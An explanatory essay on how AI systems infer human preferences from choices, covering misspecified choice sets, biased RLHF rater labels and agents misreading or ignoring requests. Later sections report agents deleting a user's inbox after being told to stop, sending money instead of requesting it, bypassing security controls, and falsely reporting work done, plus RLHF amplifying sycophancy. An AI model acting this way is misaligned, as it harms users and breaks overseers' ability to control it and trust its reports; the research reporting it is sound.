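A sensible choice can mislead an observer who is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but its packaging was dull and she didn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

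Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she values the flashy packet 1 point more or 1 point less than the other, with β = 1. If she compared the two, buying the flashy one raises the probability that she prefers it from 0.5 to 0.73. If she noticed only the flashy one, she would have bought it either way, and the probability should stay at 0.5. After ten such purchases, a robot that wrongly assumes she compared them puts the odds that she prefers the flashy packet at about 22,000 to 1, because it grows more confident with each purchase even though none is evidence of what she prefers.

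Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids containing lava. They gave a robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have taken, then measured how much reward it lost compared with acting on the correct list. The median loss was zero, because the error often didn't change what the robot did. When the robot's list contained all of the person's routes plus extra ones, including the best route overall, the average loss was 0.23. When each list contained routes that the other lacked, and only the robot's included the best one, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

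In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. For example, suppose a person can choose only between two terrible routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes she chose from a set that includes that route and several better ones, but not the one she rejected. Her choice looks like the worst available, so the robot concludes that she wants to walk through lava.

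Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, since a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This reduces the risk of a complete reversal, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. They also propose that a robot check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

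### Acting or teaching

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a person showing a robot where it may walk. Pavement is always allowed, and the robot needs to find out whether grass is too. A "literal" person just walks to her destination, so if grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either surface. A "pedagogic" person is trying to teach the robot, so she always walks on the grass when it is allowed.

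Now suppose she walks on the pavement, and the robot began with a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed. The probability falls to one third if the robot assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. Zero is right if she is teaching, but if she just felt like taking the pavement, the robot has become certain, without good evidence, that grass is forbidden.

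Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where a person and a robot share a goal, taking a teacher literally is a safer mistake than expecting a lesson from a literal person. A robot that takes people literally does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher adapts to help it. With a literal person, that robot does at least as well as one that expects a lesson, because it has the right model of her. The first mistake therefore can't lead to a worse result than the second.

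They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had crossed coloured grids, some only to earn points and others also to teach another person. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the teaching group. Simulations suggest that this inconsistency lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, too little to explain the whole result.

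Milli and Dragan also gave the robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted people's movements much better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain why with an example, restated here as grocery orders. Three orders come from fruit lovers (two of apples and one mixed box) and six from chocolate lovers (two mixed boxes and four of chocolate). Model 1 correctly sets the probability that a chocolate lover orders a mixed box at one third, while Model 2 sets it at two thirds. The nine orders are therefore four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2. But Model 2 does better at identifying who placed each order, giving the correct set of answers a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for Model 1.

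Both models start from the assumption that the two groups place equal numbers of orders, when chocolate lovers place twice as many. Model 2 makes worse predictions but better inferences because its second error partly cancels this one. A developer who fixed only the second error would improve the predictions and make the inferences worse.

### What the person knew and planned

A similar gap between prediction and inference appears when the observer misjudges what someone knows or plans. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system that infers a person's goals from her typing. She often forgets her passwords and has to reset them. If the system assumes she remembers everything, it might infer that she likes resetting passwords.

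They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, a model that allowed only random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it on the ninth day, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared ended up close to its starting value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

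Long plans can also make a wrong model hard to detect. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A system that identifies her goal but gets a few details of her plan wrong could easily score lower, so a developer who compares the two on accuracy would choose the wrong one. The error becomes obvious only when circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal appears, the first system still predicts that she will carry on with the boring work, and an assistant built on it might find her more of it.

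Steinhardt and Evans point out that the available data makes this mistake more likely. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result. Many datasets also consist of short snapshots of different people, so they don't show any individual's plans.

### Which errors matter most

These studies measure errors on different scales, so their numbers can't be compared, but how each error works suggests a rough ranking.

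A wrong β probably does the least lasting harm. Skalse and Abate note that under noisy rationality, any error in β multiplies every inferred reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. A wrong β can still make an assistant far too confident after only a few choices. Villin and colleagues prove a related result for a demonstrator who acts as if her wants were slightly different from what they are. A system that learns from her does about as well in new environments as she would herself, apart from the usual error due to limited data. But the result holds only if the same slightly different wants explain her behaviour everywhere, and no single ranking of the two snacks explains someone who orders fruit in advance and takes chocolate on the spot.

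Mistakes about a person's circumstances, such as what she could see, what she knew and what she was working towards, seem the most dangerous. They can lead the system to infer the opposite of what she wants even when she chose as well as anyone could, and watching her for longer in the same circumstances only makes it more certain of the wrong answer. Ignoring a systematic bias can be just as harmful, but even a rough model of the right kind of bias often prevents much of the harm. Confusing acting with teaching is easier to guard against, since a literal reading is a reasonable default. A record of which snacks the app displayed and how long before delivery she ordered would probably help the grocery assistant more than a better estimate of β.

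## Biased judgements in the feedback that trains language models

Companies that train language models also infer what people want from their choices, and mostly assume that people's errors are random. Raters, often paid contractors, compare a model's answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns their choices into a score that the model learns to maximise. An error that many raters share can therefore affect everyone who uses the model.

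### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then train the reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first stage.

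The second stage relies on one formula:

P(rater picks A over B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score, and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The formula is noisy rationality with two options. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey of RLHF relates it to latent utility estimation, or working out a hidden value from visible choices. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

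Developers usually fix β at one value for every rater and every comparison. The formula then allows for errors and makes them more likely when two answers are close in value, but it gives an error the same probability whether the better answer is long or short, blunt or flattering. If three in four raters pick the worse answer because it is longer, training can fit their choices only by scoring that answer higher, whatever value β is fixed at. The gap is ln(3) / β, which is 1.1 points if β is 1 and 11 points if β is 0.1.

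### Errors that do not average out

Collecting more comparisons makes a reward model more confident in a systematic error. Suppose two answers are equally good and a bias leads raters to pick the longer one 53 per cent of the time. After 100 comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 63 per cent, so the developers can't tell whether raters favour length. After 10,000, it runs from about 52 to 54 per cent, and the bias looks like clear evidence that people value length.

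Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace the effect of a 3-point bias towards longer answers in the labels through the rest of the process. The reward model scores the longer answer 0.12 points higher. In the ideal version of the third stage, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.1, the lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 3.3. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the longer one 77 per cent of the time.

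Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens for one bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user. When training optimises only weakly for high scores, it makes the model agree with false beliefs more often if the reward model scores agreement higher, on average, than correction. The size of the change also depends on p × (1 − p), where p is how often the starting model agrees. This factor is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 per cent of the time, so a model that rarely agrees changes little. When training optimises more strongly, rare answers with very high scores can determine whether agreement rises or falls.

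Real training data contain imbalances that could start this process. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. Some of those lists may have been better answers, so the researchers tried to separate style from quality. They rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, while trying to keep everything else the same. When people and reward models chose between answers, the models disagreed with the majority of people in about 39 per cent of cases. People were slightly less likely to choose answers with these features (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose them (+0.36).

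A reward model can also have a bias that its raters lack, because it has learned to judge answers by a superficial feature. The disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent when the model was also trained on examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse.

Some labels may not record a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases in which one person rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Among 281 such comparisons of equivalent requests, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases, though all of these came from only three pairs of requests.

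The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may come partly from how the researchers measured consistency, since someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the most inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

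Developers don't need human raters where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less important for this reason, but point out that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### Raters' beliefs and working conditions

A rater's choice also depends on what she thinks the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who wants the car to arrive quickly and safely should choose the cliff road if the car will drive perfectly, and the longer road if it won't. If she overestimates the car's ability, training on her choice could lead it to take the cliff road and drive off the edge.

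For a simplified case with no random errors, they prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected total reward is at most δ / (1 − γ) below the best that training could have achieved, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a misjudgement of 1 point could lower expected total reward by up to 100 points.

They also simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs, and raters with different beliefs about how much control it had over its movements. Accurate beliefs usually led to better scores, but not always. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect control. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, raters who assumed perfect control did better, with 3.1 against 1.5.

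In one experiment, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one. The researchers collected data from 259 people and analysed 46 in each group after quality checks. Participants who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

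The difference was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. Someone comparing two plans by a coding agent may likewise have to guess whether the agent could finish the bolder one, but a driving study can't show how much that guess would matter. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the current system does, including its failures.

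Working conditions could affect raters' choices by changing their mood and attention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under lasting strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour answers that give immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They propose ways to test this but have not measured an effect. Most evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderators, and much less is public about the people who rank a model's answers.

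Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Their labels contain about as much information as those of 48 independent raters, since 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) is 47.8. The correlation makes a bias harder to measure, though it doesn't change the bias's average size. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't remove a shared bias, because they would agree on the biased answer.

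One of their five predictions is that raters increasingly favour validating answers as they see more distressing content. Only companies with records of individual raters can test that. Outsiders could test another prediction, that a model's validating style appears mainly in replies to distressed users. But a company might have chosen that style deliberately, so finding this pattern would not show that strained raters caused it.

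### RLHF as a survey

Survey researchers have long studied how the wording and layout of a question affect the answers. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) compares labelling to a web survey, in which a person reads a prompt and picks from fixed options. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation, because the results determine what a model may say. Companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. The paper applies the standards of survey research and finds weaknesses in how well the questions measure what they are meant to, how companies define the population that raters represent, and how they combine and interpret the answers.

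One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both can answer consistently, so asking each of them twice would not reveal the difference. The order of the answers can also affect raters' judgements. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports recency effects when raters listened to spoken answers one after the other, and recommends varying the order.

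Replacing the raters with a language model does not remove these problems. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 reasonable versions of the task. The models mostly repeated their labels when given the same version again. But across versions, the share of tweets they labelled as offensive or hateful varied with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for people across five versions. Even asking the models how confident they were changed their labels.

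If wording affects people's choices, developers could also use it to make those choices easier to interpret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to choose in the way the formula assumes, rather than changing the formula. People learned a fixed scoring system (−1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination), then compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle.

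A person can judge a route by the points it collected or by the quality of the decisions behind it. For example, buying a lottery ticket may be a poor decision even if the ticket wins. An algorithm built on the assumption that people judge outcomes will misinterpret the choices of people who judge decisions.

Training people to judge in one of these ways made their choices fit that way of judging better, with 10 people in each group. Changing only the question had smaller effects, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well choices fitted the matching formula.

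Training people to judge decisions also failed to carry over to a new game, which the researchers attribute to tiredness. People trained to count points did so, but the reward functions inferred from their choices performed relatively poorly, apparently because too many reward functions were consistent with the points alone.

Raters of language models usually compare single answers, where the two ways of judging mostly give the same result. The distinction will matter more for agents that carry out long tasks. Developers can use better wording to learn which question a rater was answering, but they still have to decide which question best reflects what people want.

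### Giving each label its own β

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the raters and the question alone and vary β. A separate language model, the judge, reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice. It estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Each label then gets its own β:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

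The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.9 looks biased and gets a β of logistic(−4), or 0.02, while one with D = 0.1 looks unbiased and gets logistic(4), or 0.98. While the reward model still scores the two answers equally, the second label changes the scores about 55 times as much as the first. In their main experiment, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes β fall steeply, from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

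D describes the rater's choice as well as the problem. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids this mistake gives an especially useful label, and the method keeps it. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, setting β only by whether the problem was likely to cause bias gave 9.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as a fixed β. Setting it by the chosen answer gave 54.6 per cent.

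The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had two options, one that a biased person would pick and one that counted as correct. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters' labels, normally with three biased labels for each unbiased one. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the language model Mistral 7B, which they tested on 2,900 other questions.

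| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with a separate β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model's accuracy was 42.4 per cent. With three biased labels to one, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as the formula implies. The method also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, did not change significantly.

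The top row of the table suggests that most of the improvement comes from the judge. With one biased label for each unbiased one, the raters as a group give no indication of which answer is correct, yet accuracy reaches 82.7 per cent. The results for individual biases fit this explanation. For each of the 21 biases where the judge picked out the more biased answer over 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse its scores where they were consistently backwards.

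Lowering β also discards most of the information that a biased choice may still contain. For the grocery shopper's seven choices, the model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.34 that she preferred chocolate. If the assistant instead sets β to 0.02 for the five choices on the spot and 0.98 for the two advance orders, the probability falls to 0.13. The assistant still concludes that she prefers fruit, but it is too confident, because someone who prefers chocolate would take it on the spot more often than someone who prefers fruit.

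The experiment does not test the method on real raters. Each simulated label was either the correct answer or a textbook error, but a real rater may choose a long answer because length impresses her, because she wants the detail, or both. The questions also had an answer key, but when someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend, there is no key showing which reply a biased rater would choose, and the judge might mistake a matter of taste for a bias.

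The judge may have biases of its own. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A judge with this bias could give less weight to raters who resisted flattery. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, and defend doing so only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. Researchers could test the method on real preferences by asking raters to judge the same answers twice, first quickly and then with time to think, and checking whether the choices the judge discounted were the ones the raters later changed.

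## How language models and agents misread requests

Raters teach a model by comparing its answers, but users mostly tell it what to do. Users choose their words to be understood, so a request seems like better evidence of intent than a record of someone's snacks, but it is still behaviour from which the listener has to infer what they want. When the grocery shopper types "Add some snacks to my order", she doesn't mention price, quantity or nuts, and she would be annoyed if the app asked her about all of them.

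### What speakers leave unsaid

People leave things out because they expect listeners to fill the gaps from shared context. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in his essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that speakers normally cooperate by giving as much information as the listener needs, and no more, and by keeping to the point. Listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but mentioning a garage they knew was shut would be pointless, so the driver can infer that it is probably open.

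In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this idea into mathematics, in what researchers now call the rational speech act model. It treats speaking as a noisily rational choice, like picking a snack. The speaker chooses words according to how well a literal-minded listener would recover her meaning from them, minus the effort of saying them:

P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(β × (ln P_literal(meaning | words) − cost of the words))

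The real listener then applies Bayes' rule to that speaker's choice of words.

Suppose β is 1 and the shopper either wants snacks without nuts or doesn't mind nuts. She can say "Add some snacks", which carries no penalty, or add "no nuts", which carries a penalty of 1. A literal listener who hears the short request learns nothing about nuts and keeps its prior. If it hears the long one, it knows she wants snacks without nuts.

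She first asks a workmate who knows about the colleague's allergy and so starts with a probability of 0.95 that she wants no nuts. If she wants none, the short request scores 0.95 and the long one exp(−1), or 0.37, so she uses the short one 72 per cent of the time. If she doesn't mind nuts, she always uses the short one. The workmate hears the short request, compares 0.95 × 0.72 with 0.05 × 1, and concludes with a probability of 0.93 that she wants no nuts, even though she didn't mention them.

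Then she types the same words into the app, which has no information about the colleague, only that 5 per cent of shoppers avoid nuts. The app calculates that a shopper who wanted no nuts would use this short request only 12 per cent of the time, because it would score 0.05 for that shopper, against 0.37 for the long request that mentions nuts. The app therefore lowers the probability that she wants no nuts from 0.05 to 0.006.

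| Listener | Before the request | After "Add some snacks" |
|---|---|---|
| Workmate who knows of the allergy | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| App that doesn't | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The app treated her silence as evidence against the condition, so it ended up further from the truth than a literal listener, which would have stayed at 0.05. Milli and Dragan's robot made the same mistake when it assumed that someone who was just walking was trying to teach it. The app's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that she chose her words for a listener who knew as little as it did. She has known about the allergy for so long that she no longer thinks to mention it.

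Whether a request is underspecified depends on both its words and the listener's context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses this to distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to "handle" some payment requests. That could mean paying them, rejecting them or just listing them, and the agent pays them. "Handle" would have been clear enough if the agent had known how this user always deals with such requests.

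### What models assume about people

A listener without the context has to rely on general expectations about what people want and how they choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested those expectations in five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. It tested how the models predict people's choices from what they want, and how they infer what people want from their choices.

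To test the forward direction, the researchers used 9,831 choices between two gambles, each of which at least 15 people had faced. The models predicted what a participant would pick, sometimes immediately and sometimes after reasoning step by step. The researchers compared these predictions with people's real choices and with the choice that has the higher expected value, meaning the gamble that pays more on average. An even chance of $100 pays $50 on average, which is more than a sure $40, but many people would take the $40.

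When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. For Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, the correlation was 0.57. When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions didn't closely follow either people's choices or expected value, and some of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

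The models had still learned something about people. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with real choices, compared with 0.48 for expected value alone, so when they departed from expected value, they tended to move toward what people actually chose. Expected value is also a narrow standard of rationality, since someone who takes the sure $40 because she needs it for the rent hasn't made a mistake.

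To test how well models infer preferences from choices, Liu and colleagues borrowed a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants had seen 47 choices in which someone picked a set of sweets that included a target sweet, and had ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked the target. Picking only the target over a bag of two other sweets is stronger evidence than picking it over one. In a second version the items were electric shocks, and picking only the target over two others is weaker evidence than picking it over one, because anyone would take one shock over two. The models compared the choices in pairs, and the researchers combined these judgements into a ranking.

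When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of the sweets correlated 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with that of a model that uses Bayes' rule and assumes people choose rationally with some noise. For shocks, its correlation with people was 0.87. When it answered without reasoning first, its correlation with people for sweets fell to 0.65.

People, like models, read other people's choices as more rational than those choices are. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can seem so human because the people judging them share this assumption. The shared assumption also makes the error hard to catch. If an assistant concludes from five bars of chocolate that a shopper simply likes chocolate best, an onlooker asked to check the conclusion will probably accept it. As with the onlookers who judged Evans and colleagues' diner, an inference can match people's judgments and still be wrong.

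As its authors point out, the study did not have people predict others' choices in the same gambles, so it doesn't show whether the models overrate human rationality more than people do. Earlier research they cite found that people expect others' choices to follow expected value more closely than their own do, which suggests that people and models at least err in the same direction.

An observer can misjudge a choice by assuming too much rationality, or by ignoring which options the person had, as with the shopper who bought the flashy peanuts because she hadn't seen the others. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The models were told that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these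 choices don't show that people like Tenits. At most, they show that people don't favour Tanas strongly enough to accept the smaller sum.

The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. Across 400 separate sessions, they favoured the sure sum more when it was in the currency people had picked. The effect was about as strong as in a companion experiment where people had accepted a smaller sum to get their favoured currency, a choice that does show a preference. It weakened when choosing the currency people had picked meant giving up half the money. In its written answers, GPT-4o always described people as preferring the currency they had chosen.

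The prompt's wording may partly explain the failure. It told the models that people "tend to treat them differently" and used the word "prefer" for every choice, and a human reader might well have been swayed by it too. Yechiam and Tarabeih had no human comparison group. GPT-4o also took the alternatives into account when it ranked sweets, at least when it reasoned first, so the failure may depend a good deal on how the model is asked.

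Both studies used old models, and more recent work addresses the question only indirectly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length maximise expected gains in their own choices unless told to do otherwise. If such a model predicts people's choices from what it would do itself, the old error should persist, but whether it predicts this way is a guess. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss of a coin. The average prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a small sum to play. Asking the models to reason as humans do removed some extreme bids but left most of their response patterns unchanged. A model may bid a sensible-looking sum only because it has learned that people answer such questions with small numbers.

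*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) examines how models judge people. It reports that two frontier models share the human fault of condemning someone for a statistically sound guess about whether a person is likely to be a man, even though the models make the same guess themselves. Models also resembled human onlookers in the example with the sweets.

### Misreading a request and ignoring one

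When an assistant does something its user didn't want, it may have misread an incomplete request or failed to follow a clear one. More context or a better model of the user can fix a misreading, but neither will help if the assistant doesn't act on what it has already been told.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a plain case of the latter. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", an instruction that needed no interpretation. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. The paper also gives a milder example, in which an agent asked to request $30 from a man called Daniel sends him $30 instead.

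In practice, these two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. A user who complains that an agent ignored her instruction is judging by what she meant, and the instruction may have been less explicit than she remembers. An agent can also lose track of an early instruction during a long task, which looks like disobedience to an observer. Still, the three largest recent studies of these failures measure rather different mixtures of the two kinds, so people can easily quote a figure for one as though it described the other.

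### Friction in a quarter of a million conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied misreadings in ordinary use by analysing 249,834 conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. A language model answered a fixed list of questions about each one, and Anthropic's analysis system gave the researchers only totals and descriptions for groups of similar conversations.

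Most requests contained little detail. On a six-point scale from vague goals to precise criteria, the most common score was 2 and the average was 2.74. In 81.5 per cent of conversations, users wrote in terse commands. Scores were about a fifth higher for high-stakes tasks than for throwaway ones, while the length of conversations nearly doubled, from 6.5 turns to 12.4. People seem to supply many of their conditions only after seeing a first attempt.

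The researchers found friction, which they define as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7 per cent of conversations. The last column here is calculated by multiplying their figures.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| An underspecified request and a wrong guess, compounding each other | 42.0% | 21% |
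| The model alone, mostly limits on what it could do or invented facts | 38.6% | 19% |
| The user alone, nearly always an underspecified request | 19.4% | 10% |

Underspecified requests thus played a part in about 61 per cent of the conversations with friction, or 30 per cent of all conversations. Friction includes any loop of clarification, so it doesn't always mean failure. Shao and colleagues count it as productive when it leads to a better result or a clearer understanding.

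Users' responses to friction fit the account of requests as words plus context. Nearly half of those who met friction tried to repair it directly, by correcting the model or supplying what was missing, and 61.8 per cent of these repairs were productive. Probing for the misunderstanding, such as by asking a clarifying question, was productive slightly more often, at 67.1 per cent. Rewording the same request worked less well. If the listener lacks a fact, rewording will not supply it. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since people presumably reword when they can't tell what has gone wrong, and those may be the harder cases.

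The percentages are less exact than they look. To develop each question, the researchers labelled ten conversations from a public collection by hand and compared their labels with a model's. At first, the labels matched 56 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100 per cent, but that figure covers only the ten conversations they used to tune the questions. They could not check the labels on the Claude conversations, and they expect some are wrong.

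The labelling model also saw only the transcript. If the shopper's order arrives with nuts and she never comes back to complain, the conversation contains no friction. If a user changes her mind halfway through, her first request can look underspecified in hindsight. The 42.0 per cent could therefore underestimate or overestimate misreading. The figure also covers only one company's chatbot and excludes Anthropic's agent products, where an agent that guesses wrong can delete a file before anyone has read its guess.

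### What people report about agents

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints about agents. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and looked for accounts of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task. By reading samples and having a language model search for types they had missed, they identified 23 kinds of failure. A model then flagged 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. About 95 per cent of its flags were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

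Unlike the Claude study, this taxonomy counts ignored instructions separately. The table shows the categories most relevant to the distinction between misreading an instruction and ignoring it. The last column is an interpretation and isn't part of the taxonomy.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures | Misread or ignored? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Ignored |
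| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% | Mostly ignored |
| Acted on work outside the task | 7.5% | Often misread |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | Either |
| Planned work the user never asked for | 1.8% | Misread |

On this evidence, users complain more about agents that disregard what they said than about agents that guess wrongly at what they left unsaid. This may partly be because users readily report an ignored instruction, while someone who gave a vague one may blame themselves. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31 per cent of reported failures at the start of the period to 21 per cent at the end. Agents running on uselessly or using too many resources made up a growing share of reports, which pushes the other shares down.

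Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the shares as rates, and their survey supports this. In July and August 2026 they gave each of 73 experienced agent users short scenarios covering five kinds of failure and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. How often participants had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often Reddit users reported it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Unprompted recall also missed failures. When asked at the start to describe a failure from their own experience, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

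The participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, and the rank correlation between the two ratings was −0.61 across the 23 kinds. Bypassing a security control, acting on something important without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done were all among the serious, hard-to-notice failures. The last made up 10.3 per cent of the Reddit reports, and it can hide the others because many users learn what an agent did from the agent's own summary.

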